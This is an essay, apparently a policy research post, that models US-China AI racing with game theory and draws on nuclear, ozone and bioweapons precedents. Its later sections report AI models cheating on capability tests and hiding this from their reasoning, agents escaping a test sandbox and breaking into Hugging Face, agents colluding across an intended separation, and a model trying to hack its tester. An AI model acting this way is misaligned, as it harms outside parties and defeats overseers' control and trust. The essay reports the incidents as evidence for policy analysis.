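"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version of the same sentence, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "AI Dialogue". American officials who speak of "SI" therefore do not necessarily mean systems that far exceed human ability, and their use of the term is not evidence that Washington is trying to build such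 systems.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When he agreed to the alert system, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

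In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted this among the main achievements of the trip and said that it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. He was probably right about the competition, so the agreement is weak evidence of which game they are in. Each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons whatever the other does, which makes this issue something like a Harmony game.

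Similarly, a state that intended to race could still want an incident channel, both to be warned if an AI system escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory and to avoid a war caused by a misunderstanding. It is also unclear how much the channel will be used. Berkowitz notes that the governments have not defined which incidents count, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not announced who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

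A government can agree even to talks for competitive reasons. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July 2026 that US-China AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. By their reasoning, a government with no interest in restraint should still attend.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent. A state might do this in either game, to improve its chance of winning in a prisoner's dilemma or to protect itself in an assurance game in case its rival did not stop. But because the restrictions were costly to both countries, they are better evidence that Washington expects the competition to continue than a speech would be.

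The agreements are still useful. American players in RAND's emergency exercises asked for a private channel to Beijing that was in place before a crisis, and there is now at least a promise of one. Governments could later use the same meetings to make offers that would reveal more about their preferences.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The American case against a pause usually assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in a 2026 book chapter. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it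 to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat, although some of those who spread the story about China probably believe it.

Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute has used the plan to argue against a one-sided moratorium. The plan shows that at least one large Chinese company has the same ambition as its American competitors. The Chinese government may not share that ambition, but a company of Alibaba's size could hardly pursue it for long if Beijing objected.

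China's chip purchases are ambiguous. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A government that expected a decisive contest within a few years would presumably want every good chip it could get. The low orders therefore suggest that Beijing is planning for a longer competition, or fears dependence on American suppliers more than delay.

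Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. China plainly competes with the United States in AI products, chips and military uses, but it could do so without expecting one system to decide the balance of power. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies only that China is visibly pursuing such a system. So do Rendall and colleagues, who limit their claim to what China says and does in public, so a secret programme would not contradict their evidence.

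If only Washington thinks there is a race, it can bring one about. Take the payoffs used earlier, with winning worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90, and a 20% risk. China is holding back, but the United States thinks there is an 80% chance that it is racing. Racing then has an expected payoff of −16.4 for the United States and pausing −20.8, so it races. China's best reply is to join in:

| | United States | China |
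|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The United States races alone | −10 | −26 |
| China joins the race | −18 | −18 |

American officials can eventually cite China's racing as proof that they were right. Someone who had not followed events from the start could not tell whether China had always intended to race or was responding to the United States.

If the United States made the opposite mistake, and paused because it wrongly believed that China was holding back, it would get −26 instead of the −18 it would have got by racing, a loss of 8 points. In this example, it would lose 10 points by racing by mistake. Racing by mistake becomes the much worse error when the risk of catastrophe is higher, but at a 5% risk, racing against a state that is holding back is not a mistake. Good intelligence about China's aims is therefore most valuable to a government that already takes the danger seriously.

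### What AI researchers expect

Governments need to estimate the probability of catastrophe before they can know their payoffs, and surveys of experts bear on that estimate. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. Rendall and colleagues report that the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would appear by 2043.

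Roussel and colleagues report a median estimate of around 5% for the risk of human extinction. But between 38% and 51% of the surveyed researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

In the LessWrong model, a government that adopted the median estimate of 5% would be in an assurance game only if it considered catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. If it considered catastrophe nine times as bad, the median would put it in a prisoner's dilemma, but the estimates of the more worried half of the field would put it at or above the risk threshold for an assurance game. Even a government that trusts the experts completely therefore cannot determine from the survey which game it is in.

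Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk in their model themselves rather than taking it from a survey answer. They considered it a reasonable figure for a wider class of disasters than extinction, partly because an earlier survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. If a race carried a 5% risk instead, equal states would be in an assurance game when the loss from catastrophe was between about 2.9 and 5.2 times the value of a safe win. At 15%, the range is 1.6 to 8.9 times. The range is narrower at 5% partly because, in their model, cutting corners adds less speed when it adds less risk.

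The researchers were not estimating the risk in a race specifically, which could be higher. They also answered in 2023. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until artificial general intelligence arrives have since shortened quickly, and the researchers might now judge the danger differently too.

Prominent individuals have expressed stronger views. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists agreed it would be safe. People chose whether to sign, so neither list shows how common these views are. The company heads kept developing AI after they signed, as one would expect either in a prisoner's dilemma or in an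 assurance game where they did not trust their competitors.

### What the American public wants

Most Americans support some limit on AI development. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll by the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2025 call, in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll had a similar result. In 2023, about 60% supported the institute's earlier proposal for a six-month pause, and a YouGov poll found that 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

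Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, take these polls as a sign that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely to hold. But polls that asked different questions cannot show a trend. They also measure worry, whereas the model depends on how catastrophe compares with the benefit of winning. A person can be very worried about extinction and still think that defeat by China would be worse.

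The 64% question does not settle the main issue, because someone could agree that nobody should build superintelligence before it is safe and still want American companies to keep working towards it. The question about a six-month pause was closer to a choice between policies, but the proposal called on all AI laboratories to stop. Respondents may have assumed that Chinese laboratories would stop too, or thought only about American companies.

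To learn which game a person's preferences fit, a pollster would have to ask about each case separately:

| Halt if China halts? | Halt if China continues? | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Harmony |
| Yes | No | Assurance game |
| No | Yes | Chicken |
| No | No | Prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock |

Pollsters could also ask whether the person would rather have both countries halt or both continue, which would separate the prisoner's dilemma from Deadlock. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite do not make this distinction. A government negotiating a pause would face a very different public depending on whether the majorities in these polls consist mostly of people who want the United States to stop whatever China does or mostly of people who would change their minds on learning that China was continuing.

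Many people probably want limits whatever China does, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. More people supported the six-month pause in 2023 than were worried about extinction. AsiaOne reports that by September 2026, Americans in both parties were complaining that data centres were taking farmland and water and raising electricity bills. A family that opposes a data centre near its home gains from stopping it even if China builds more.

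None of this shows what a government would prefer. Officials see secret intelligence about China and may care more than voters do about military power and their own positions. Voters may also support a limit without caring enough about it to change their vote. Trump kept promoting data centres while politicians in both parties distanced themselves from them. Congress has repeatedly failed to pass even narrow rules on the technology industry.

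Public opinion can still change a government's payoffs if voters punish racing. In the LessWrong model at a 5% risk, a government does 5 points better by racing than by pausing if its rival pauses, and 9.5 points better if its rival races. If voters imposed a 6-point penalty for racing, the government would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone, but it would still race if its rival did. With a 10-point penalty, it would pause in either case.

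The smaller penalty would have to affect both governments. If only American voters imposed it, China would still race, and so would the United States. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections. Public anger can still influence them, but an American poll is not evidence that it will.

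## Past cases in which evidence of shared danger did or did not change states' choices

Four past cases show how governments responded to evidence of a shared danger. Nearly every state agreed to stop causing the danger in only one of them, the destruction of the ozone layer.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the American bomb, said in a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day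 Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates Oppenheimer's visit to July 1943, but Bethe's earlier date is more plausible, because the Berkeley discussion came before the Los Alamos laboratory opened.

Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany was building a bomb too, so they pressed on while others studied the danger. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Hot air radiates energy away faster than nitrogen fusion can supply it, so the reaction would die out. The three chose values that exaggerated the danger when they were unsure of a quantity. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers their case fairly definitive but notes that they still wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

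Compton gave a different account in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. He said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a number. In 2000 Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton, and Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent thinks Compton would have corrected such a damaging statement if he had not made it.

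If the figure reflects what Compton believed, it implies an extreme view of the stakes. Had giving up the bomb meant certain defeat, someone willing to accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of ending humanity would have to think that outcome more than 300,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. If giving it up had meant only a 10% chance of defeat, the ratio would still be above 30,000. The LessWrong essay on the AI race called a ratio of nine conservative and ninety-nine plausible.

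German leaders heard about a similar danger. In 1942, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was not pleased by the idea, though Hitler sometimes joked about it. According to Nautilus, Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, rather than because of this danger.

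Trust played no part in the American decision, since the two sides were at war and never discussed the danger. Only the estimated payoffs changed, in favour of going ahead, so it is unknown whether the United States would have stopped if the calculations had confirmed the danger. The episode shows that specialists can quickly settle a question that depends on well-understood physics, although Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying for years.

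### Nuclear winter

By 1983 both superpowers knew that a nuclear war would probably destroy them, mainly because the victim of an attack would retaliate. A planner could still imagine a first strike that destroyed the enemy's missiles before they were launched. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues warned that year that the whole world would suffer even if one side disabled the other's arsenal first. They argued that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for months. If they were right, even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker, which lowered the payoff from attacking alone.

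American weapons scientists had reached a similar result before the paper appeared. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes an internal study from August 1983 by Lawrence Livermore, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. The study assumed a war with about 6,300 warheads and found that smoke could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. It listed many uncertainties, such as how much smoke would form and how long it would stay in the air. Teller, who had helped to found the laboratory, looked for ways to refute the theory but conceded that nobody had ruled it out.

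Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Pentagon to assess the research. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes the Pentagon's 1985 reply, in which it said the findings only strengthened the existing aim of preventing nuclear war. The Pentagon doubted that fear of the climate effects would deter Soviet leaders by itself, partly because the United States could not know what they believed or how those beliefs would affect them in a crisis. It also complained that Soviet scientists mostly repeated American analysis and that Moscow used it for propaganda.

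American intelligence had the same difficulty. In a December 1984 assessment, analysts said they understood Soviet research on nuclear winter fairly well and knew what Soviet leaders said in public, but not what they privately thought (scope note, in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*). Washington could learn little from Moscow's public warnings, because the Soviet Union had reason to criticise American weapons whether or not it feared the climate effects. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the historian Paul Rubinson's work, writes that the Soviet authorities tried the dissident Vladimir Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism" after he campaigned on the issue at home.

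President Ronald Reagan publicly cited the nuclear winter theory in February 1985, saying in footage reproduced by Retro Report that many reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to end in "no victory for anyone". But the historian Lawrence Badash argued that the Reagan administration used nuclear winter to promote deterrence and its planned missile defences. An American official could accept the science and still conclude that the country needed more protection from Soviet missiles rather than a smaller arsenal.

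Historians disagree about how much the theory of nuclear winter contributed to arms control. Badash concluded that the theory was plausible but had little effect on policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, finds that it influenced the American debate and also resonated in the Soviet Union. Knoblauch accepts that it may have given Mikhail Gorbachev another reason to reduce military commitments that the Soviet economy could not support. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the theory increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race.

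Gorbachev's statement deserves some weight, but the agreements of the time do not look like a response to nuclear winter. The 1987 treaty that he and Reagan signed eliminated 2,692 shorter- and intermediate-range missiles but left tens of thousands of warheads in place, far more than the scientists thought would be enough to darken the sky. The treaty also required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades. Economic pressure and new leadership in Moscow explain why it accepted them better than climate models do.

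The theory of nuclear winter may have had little effect on arsenals because it was about the effects of using nuclear weapons. A state that feared nuclear winter had a stronger reason not to attack, but it still wanted missiles to deter its rival. With superintelligence, building the system could itself cause the catastrophe, so evidence of danger bears more directly on the decision to build.

Scientific doubt also weakened the case for action. In 1986 the US government's audit office, the GAO, called nuclear winter plausible but very uncertain in its report *Nuclear Winter*. Scouras and colleagues report that research had almost stopped by the end of the Cold War. It revived in 2007 with studies of a smaller, hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. Most predicted global effects, although Los Alamos found negligible ones. Governments still showed little interest, which Scouras and colleagues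 attribute mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for a treaty. European governments, whose countries also had large CFC producers, were slower to act.

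The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole probably did more to tighten the Montreal Protocol than to create it. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. The report frightened the public, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause, and Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later played down the hole's part in the talks. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Stronger evidence of the cause arrived over the following months, and in March 1988, soon after an international scientific panel reported its findings, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The parties agreed to a full phase-out in 1990.

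Restraint also cost little. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, and the largest ones expected to sell them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, so the game was Harmony for Washington.

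Many smaller or poorer countries had less to gain from their own cuts in CFCs and could benefit from everyone else's. Scott Barrett, the economist who later ran experiments on uncertain danger points, explained in a 2003 book how the Montreal Protocol dealt with these countries. Gan summarises his general argument as saying that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply. The Protocol barred members from trading CFCs, or certain products that contained them, with non-members.

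An invented example shows how such a ban can change the game. Suppose joining leaves a country 1 point worse off, after counting the gains from its own cuts, and trade in the affected goods is worth 4 points. The ban ends this trade between members and non-members. The benefits of other countries' cuts can be left out because every country receives them whether or not it joins.

| Share of trading partners in the treaty | Join | Stay out |
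|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 |
| Half | −3 | −2 |
| Two thirds | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| All | −1 | −4 |

Without the trade ban, staying out would always be 1 point better than joining, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, joining is better once about 63% of a country's trading partners have joined, so the game becomes an assurance game. The treaty also gave countries confidence that enough others would join, because it took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

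Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the restrictions, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members. From 1990 a fund also paid poorer countries for the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

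Parties to the Montreal Protocol could check compliance through production and trade records, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty survived because a few years of illegal production gave nobody a lasting advantage and did only limited harm to the ozone layer.

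### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal and might be useful to poorer enemies. Some diseases could also spread back to the attacker's own people, so for the United States this game was again close to Harmony.

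The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, although smallpox could easily have spread back into the country.

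The programme also harmed Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the work continued. This case fits well with Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not stop a race. However, the Soviet government could hide the cause, so it was under less pressure to change course than a government facing a public disaster would be.

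Many people in the programme believed that the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, said he had assumed that the Americans had just hidden their programme. The United States had in fact given up the weapons, but the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote that American intelligence had encouraged the Soviet belief by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of secret weapons work.

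This makes the case hard to classify. A state that keeps racing when its rival has visibly halted behaves as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States had halted, but a Soviet leader who thought the halt was a trick might have kept racing even in an assurance game. It is unclear what the most senior leaders believed, since telling scientists that the enemy was doing the same work was a convenient way to motivate them, whether or not it was true.

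Later events point more towards a dilemma. In December 1991 Alibek visited former American weapons sites and concluded that the American programme had ended long before. By his account, Soviet military officials still wanted the delegation to report evidence of American weapons work, and he soon resigned. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violations in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain, but Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories. A government that had cheated only out of fear should have welcomed proof of American compliance. The Russian military's habit of secrecy might explain part of its resistance, so mistrust cannot be ruled out. But better proof would probably not have been enough to end the Soviet programme.

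The convention still has no routine inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have allowed some, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. This argument resembles the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### When evidence was enough

| | Evidence of danger | Cost of restraint | Means of checking | What changed |
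|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Calculations ruled it out | Very high | None | The estimated risk fell and work continued |
| Nuclear winter | Plausible but disputed | High for cutting arsenals | Satellites, with inspections from 1987 | Attacking looked worse, with little clear effect on arsenals |
| Ozone loss | Measured, then explained | Low | Trade records and air samples | Trade rules and aid made joining worthwhile |
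| Biological weapons | Known risk of spread, and a fatal leak | Low for the United States | None | The United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded |

Evidence of danger alone did not persuade a state in any of these cases to give up something it considered decisive. It came closest to being enough when states had little to lose by holding back. The United States banned most CFC sprays and gave up biological weapons without any way to check whether others did the same, because it did not much mind acting alone. Checking becomes important when a state would suffer from stopping alone, as it would in an assurance game over AI.

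Verification is not enough by itself either. Katzke and Futerman quote Allan Krass, who wrote about nuclear verification, as saying that verification can only assist a process founded on a shared recognition of the danger and the will to act on it. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports his view, since inspectors might have exposed the programme sooner, but its leaders would still have wanted the weapons. The Montreal Protocol had strong evidence, cheap substitutes, trade rules and verification, so we can't tell from its success which of these was indispensable.

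AI lacks some of these advantages. Physicists could calculate whether nitrogen would burn, and instruments could measure ozone loss, but there is no agreed way to measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate this chance, which he calls the "Compton constant". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports Tegmark's estimate as 90%, while the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 5%.

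People who agree on the size of a risk might still disagree about what to do. Before the Brookhaven laboratory started a new particle collider, physicists assessed the remote possibility of it creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Kent recounts that one group had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but also said that an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the probability left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would find such a bound reassuring, and the group withdrew the phrase. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risks before such experiments, with advice from experts who had no stake in them.

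AI also differs from CFCs in that the same advance can make a system both more dangerous and more valuable. CFCs did not become more useful as the ozone hole grew, and a country that switched to substitutes still had refrigerators. Suppose winning is worth 10, catastrophe −90 and the risk is 8%. The risk threshold in the LessWrong model is then 10%, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma because the risk is below it. If a more capable system doubled both the risk and the value of winning, the risk would rise to 16% but the threshold would rise to about 18%, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

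Gan points out that AI has two advantages over many earlier problems, because a pause could begin with only two leading powers and both have a great deal at stake. But those powers would have much less time to catch a violation than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had. Illegal CFC production went on for years before anyone traced it, and the ozone layer could still recover. A state that secretly trained a powerful AI system for that long might already have gained a decisive advantage over its rival or lost control of the system.

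## What evidence about AI could move states from one game to the other

New evidence can change a state's payoffs or its belief about what its rival will do. Only a change in payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, or the reverse. A change in belief affects whether states already in an assurance game pause or race.

### What evidence can change

Suppose a government thinks a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, and values winning at 10, losing at −10 and catastrophe at −90. In the LessWrong model, this government is in an assurance game, and it will pause if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

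| New evidence | New estimate | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Risk of 15% | Assurance game | 63% |
| AI systems often evade control in tests | Risk of 30% | Assurance game | 26% |
| A new method keeps AI under control | Risk of 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Above 100% |
| States could recover from a loss of control | Catastrophe worth −40 | Prisoner's dilemma | Above 100% |
| Rivals can quickly copy a leader's AI | Winning worth 5, losing −5 | Assurance game | 31% |
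| Inspectors find that the rival has stopped | Confidence in the rival rises from 50% to 80% | Assurance game | 63% |

Tests of existing models can change a government's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in capability tests, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* The models rarely admitted it afterwards. The institute said this did not necessarily show malicious intent. But a government that had expected developers to detect such behaviour by asking the models should raise its estimate.

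If governments learned that they could shut down an escaped AI within months, they would expect a catastrophe to be less severe and would have less to fear from a race. If they learned instead that the loser of a race could expect to keep its independence, so that losing was worth −5 instead of −10, the risk threshold would stay at 10%, but the trust threshold would fall from 63% to 56%.

The winner's advantage would be smaller if countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, as some work cited by Rendall and colleagues argues. The advantage also depends on how easily rivals can copy a leader's AI, which is now in dispute. American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation but called the practice common in both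 countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. If the accusation is true, American companies cannot keep their lead for long, and Washington has less reason to race for one. But Washington threatened sanctions, which would make sense if it thought it could stop the copying.

The prospects for an agreement to slow down depend most on how much speed improves a state's chance of winning. In the RAND example, accelerating alone raised a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which was worth 1.6 points. If companies found that skipping safety tests saved so little time that the chance rose only to 55%, the gain would be 0.4 points. A shared loss of 1 point from the risk of catastrophe would then outweigh the gain, producing an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

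Inspectors' reports change what a state believes about its rival. In the table, a report raises the government's confidence above the trust threshold, so it pauses. At a 5% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same report would not change its decision.

### How a safety result can favour racing

A convincing method for preventing misalignment would make racing more attractive by lowering the risk that governments fear. If the method only partly succeeded, it could leave them worse off. In the example, two governments that trusted each other would pause at a 15% risk, and each would get 0. If a new method cut the risk to 5%, both would race and each would get −4.5.

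A better method that cut the risk to 1% would do less harm, because each government would then lose only 0.9 points in a mutual race. The model also leaves out the medical and economic benefits of safe AI. If those were large enough, both governments would prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt.

It also matters whether a hurried developer could use the method. If it required a year of careful testing, a state that raced would still face a 15% risk, while states that developed AI slowly together would face less. States would then have more reason to agree to go slowly.

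Governments may struggle to tell when such a result is convincing. The AI Security Institute found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, so a model that seems to behave well in a test may only have avoided detection.

### Evidence that raises the danger and the prize together

Rewritten in terms of odds, the risk threshold in the LessWrong model means that a state is in an assurance game when

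p / (1 − p) > W / |D|

The left side is the odds of catastrophe, and the right side is the value of winning divided by the loss from catastrophe. A new AI capability moves a state towards an assurance game only if it raises the odds of catastrophe by a larger factor than it raises the value of winning.

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 12%, and values winning at 10 and catastrophe at −90, is in an assurance game because the odds of catastrophe (0.136) exceed the ratio of the gain from winning to the loss from catastrophe (0.111). It then sees an impressive new capability and raises its estimate of the risk to 16% and the value of winning to 20. The odds rise to 0.190 but the ratio rises to 0.222, so the government is now in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it is more worried than before.

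A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 could move states from one game to the other. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed. The companies had told the US government, but did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

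The discovery is evidence of danger, because an AI that can find flaws in widely used cryptography might be hard to contain if it escaped. It is also evidence that such an AI would be valuable, since a state that could secretly break its rival's codes would have a large advantage in espionage and war, even without superintelligence.

The American government responded to both. On 2 December its cybersecurity agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the newer standards faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies' joint statement, on the NSA website, opens by saying the United States has long led the world in advanced technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said cooperation between the companies and the government was essential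 to "America's commercial leadership and our national security" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

The US government also halted some AI research, apparently without asking China to do the same. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. This is weak evidence that the US would pause AI development. The NSA breaks foreign codes itself and has good reason to keep such methods from rivals, so it may have ordered the halt to protect a secret.

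Soghoian argues that telling the companies to stop is unwise and will not work. The companies' statement similarly cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Some evidence supports this. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese AI models with helping them find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. The researchers rated 25 of the weaknesses critical. These findings were not necessarily comparable to the American discoveries, but they suggest that any American lead in this field could be short.

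Once a country has replaced its vulnerable cryptography under the new standards, a rival also gains much less by knowing how to break the old cryptography, although it may still decode messages it intercepted earlier. Better defences can therefore bring states closer to an assurance game without changing how much they fear AI.

Chinese officials will probably find it easier to believe that frontier AI offers an advantage than that it is dangerous. Beijing Daily reported the NSA's warning the next day, so officials could learn that American AI had found something important. But they could not check what it had found or whether the models had been hard to control. A government in that position might reasonably conclude that it needs to catch up.

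### The Hugging Face incident

Tan's examples of warning shots are hypothetical, but a real incident in July 2026 started the same debate. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, though no one had told them to do so. The newsletter attacksurfaceai describes the incident as a clear warning shot.

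Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models obtained limited private data and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models had been trying to cheat on the test.

OpenAI investigated with help from outside security specialists. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, some despite recognizing that it went beyond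 their assigned task.

That same week, the UK's AI Security Institute said that a model it was testing had tried to hack the institute's systems but had done no damage. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said this was a separate incident. The British case is still useful evidence because a government body had seen similar behaviour directly.

How much an incident like this should change a government's estimate depends on how much more likely the incident was if AI is hard to control. Suppose the government thinks it equally likely that AI is hard to control, with a 25% risk of catastrophe from a race, or easier to control, with a 5% risk. Its overall estimate is 15%. If the incident was twice as likely in the first case, the estimate should rise to about 18%, and the trust threshold should fall from 63% to about 49%. If it was only 1.2 times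 as likely, the estimate should rise to just 16%. A government that thinks careless testing would have caused such an incident either way has little reason to change its estimate.

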